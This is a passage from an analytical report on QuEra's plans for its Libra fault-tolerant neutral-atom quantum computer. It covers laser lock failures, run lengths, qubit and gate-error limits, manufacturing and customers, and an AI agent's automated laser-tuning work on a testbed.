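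(e^(λt) − 1) × (1/λ + R)

At 0.16 drops an hour, a 24-hour run would fail 43 times on average before finishing and take more than 11 days. Recovering the laser in 14 seconds after each drop would add only 10 minutes, while 70-minute call-outs would add 50 hours. Reducing the drops to one a week would cut the total to about 26 hours. Claude's tuning work therefore matters more for long calculations than the recovery controller, even though the controller received most of the attention.

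### How long a run really lasts

Whether the laser error rate will limit Libra depends on how long its programs must run without a break. QuEra's "hours or days" could describe a single run or a job made up of many shorter ones. Libra's design allows for about a million logical operations, which would take about 17 minutes if they ran one after another at a millisecond each. Even at the soak test's upper bound, about 96% of such runs would finish without a drop, and each drop would ruin only one of the 80 or so runs in a day.

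Many runs would fail for another reason. With N operations and an error rate of p for each, the chance of avoiding both logical errors and lock drops is

e^(−Np − λt)

A program of a million operations with an error rate of one in a million averages one logical error per run (Np = 1), so only 37% of full-length runs would be free of logical errors even with perfect lasers. If laser locks drop at the upper-bound rate, 35% of 17-minute runs would avoid both logical errors and lock drops. Customers will have to repeat such programs anyway, so a few extra repeats for laser faults would hardly matter.

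Libra's successor should perform about a billion operations, which would take 11.6 days at a millisecond each. Running many operations in parallel would shorten this, but the machine would still need lasers that hold their locks for weeks. The laser error rate is probably a minor issue for Libra, unless its operations take much longer than a millisecond, but a serious one for its successor.

### The other limits on Libra

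Most of the obstacles between a Gemini-class machine and Libra would remain if every laser looked after itself.

The most obvious obstacle is the number of qubits. QuEra's ratio of about 40 physical qubits to each logical one depends on newer error-correcting codes, while older estimates assumed about 1,000. Theoretical work at Caltech also supports a lower requirement, estimating that 10,000 to 20,000 qubits could be enough for a fully realized quantum computer. But the largest neutral-atom array has only 6,100 atoms, and nobody has yet used it for calculations, according to Developments Today's *A Bold Timeline for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing*, which summarizes a New Scientist report.

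Ivezic considers gate errors the biggest risk to Libra. Simulations of some of the most efficient codes use a two-qubit error rate of 0.1%, whereas the best neutral-atom gates have error rates of 0.3% to 0.5%, and QuEra's own Gemini-class machine has a rate of 0.8%. Better laser control is one of the remedies Ivezic lists, so quieter lasers could help Libra work at all, which may be more valuable than saving staff time. The benefit depends on how much of the error comes from laser noise. If noise accounts for a quarter of a 0.8% error rate, removing all of it would still leave 0.6%.

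The conventional computer that interprets the error checks must also keep up with the quantum computer. Ivezic notes that nobody has demonstrated this in real time for 256 logical qubits with these codes. QuEra is working on the problem with NVIDIA.

Making all of this work together may be harder than any single part. Ivezic is broadly optimistic about QuEra because experiments have already demonstrated the main components, but expects turning them into a reliable cloud service to take years of engineering. Jonathan King, chief scientist of the rival company Atom Computing, made a similar point to New Scientist. In June, King described Atom Computing in *Quantum Error Correction with Toric Code* (2026) as the first neutral-atom company to demonstrate many rounds of effective error correction. King has an obvious interest in the comparison, but long programs do need many rounds. At one round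 per millisecond, an hour-long program needs 3.6 million. One of the researchers behind the Harvard experiments on which QuEra's design builds told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that fault-tolerant machines are clearly possible but will take "a lot of effort and technical development".

QuEra's earlier plans are a reason for caution about the 2028 date. In January 2024, the company planned to launch a machine that year with 10 logical qubits and more than 256 physical ones, according to insideHPC's *QuEra Releases Quantum Roadmap* (2024). The physical count fits the Gemini-class design, but QuEra now calls Libra its first fault-tolerant computer. Nothing suggests that a shortage of laser specialists caused the change in plans.

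### Building machines and finding customers

Some of the work that limits production is manual, so an agent that works through software can't do it. QuEra has advertised for a laser technician to build small batches of parts that are too few or too urgent for an outside manufacturer. The technician also has to join optical fibres that preserve the light's polarization, by rotating the two ends into alignment, fusing them and measuring how much light the joint loses. If each machine needs weeks of such assembly, QuEra would need more technicians, simpler designs or outside suppliers to build many machines a year.

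Neutral-atom machines have advantages for installation besides not needing a large refrigerator. Boger says one fits on roughly two dining tables and uses tens of kilowatts. But the lasers, unlike the atoms, are not identical, which is one reason so much of the expert work goes into them.

Deployments also depend on who would buy more machines. Bob Sorensen, an analyst at Hyperion Research, said in QuEra's June announcement that supercomputing centres and government programmes want a disciplined, visible strategy before they commit substantial resources. Cheaper upkeep should make a purchase easier to justify, but for most buyers it probably matters less than whether the machine can do something useful.

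AWS warns that Libra's first users will also have to work closely with hardware and software specialists to fit their problems to the machine, and that the initial devices will have limited capacity. QuEra is inviting organizations to start this work now through a programme called the FTQC Founders Circle. If each serious user needs months of help from QuEra's scientists, those scientists could become the next bottleneck.

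### Beyond the first laser

QuEra expects the same approach to work for other subsystems and argues that automating each one will make the next cheaper to automate. Its work on the second wavelength supports this only partly, because it used the same kind of laser and the existing sensitivity maps. A system that moves atoms or corrects their positions would need new measurements, new limits and a new testbed, and the laser testbed has about $0.7 million of hardware. The experience of working with an agent, such as how to set limits and what to count as proof, carries over most easily. Agents in other laboratories have already calibrated atoms and superconducting qubits, so QuEra's expectation is reasonable, but its own August results cover only the laser.

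In August, QuEra planned to move the recovery controller from the testbed to live machines and to package the tuning workflow as a program that runs without Claude. The published results still seem to come only from the testbed. In November, QuEra joined a $12 million project, led by Harvard and funded by the US Department of Energy, to design error correction with AI, which is a different problem from laser tuning (QuEra, 2026).

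A live machine will be a harder test than the testbed because the controller will have to stop the job queue when a laser fails, mark the affected results as invalid and restart only when the atoms respond correctly. Aquila would be a convenient place to try this because engineers are nearby and it has a long record for comparison. The main measure of success would be how often someone still has to drive in at night.
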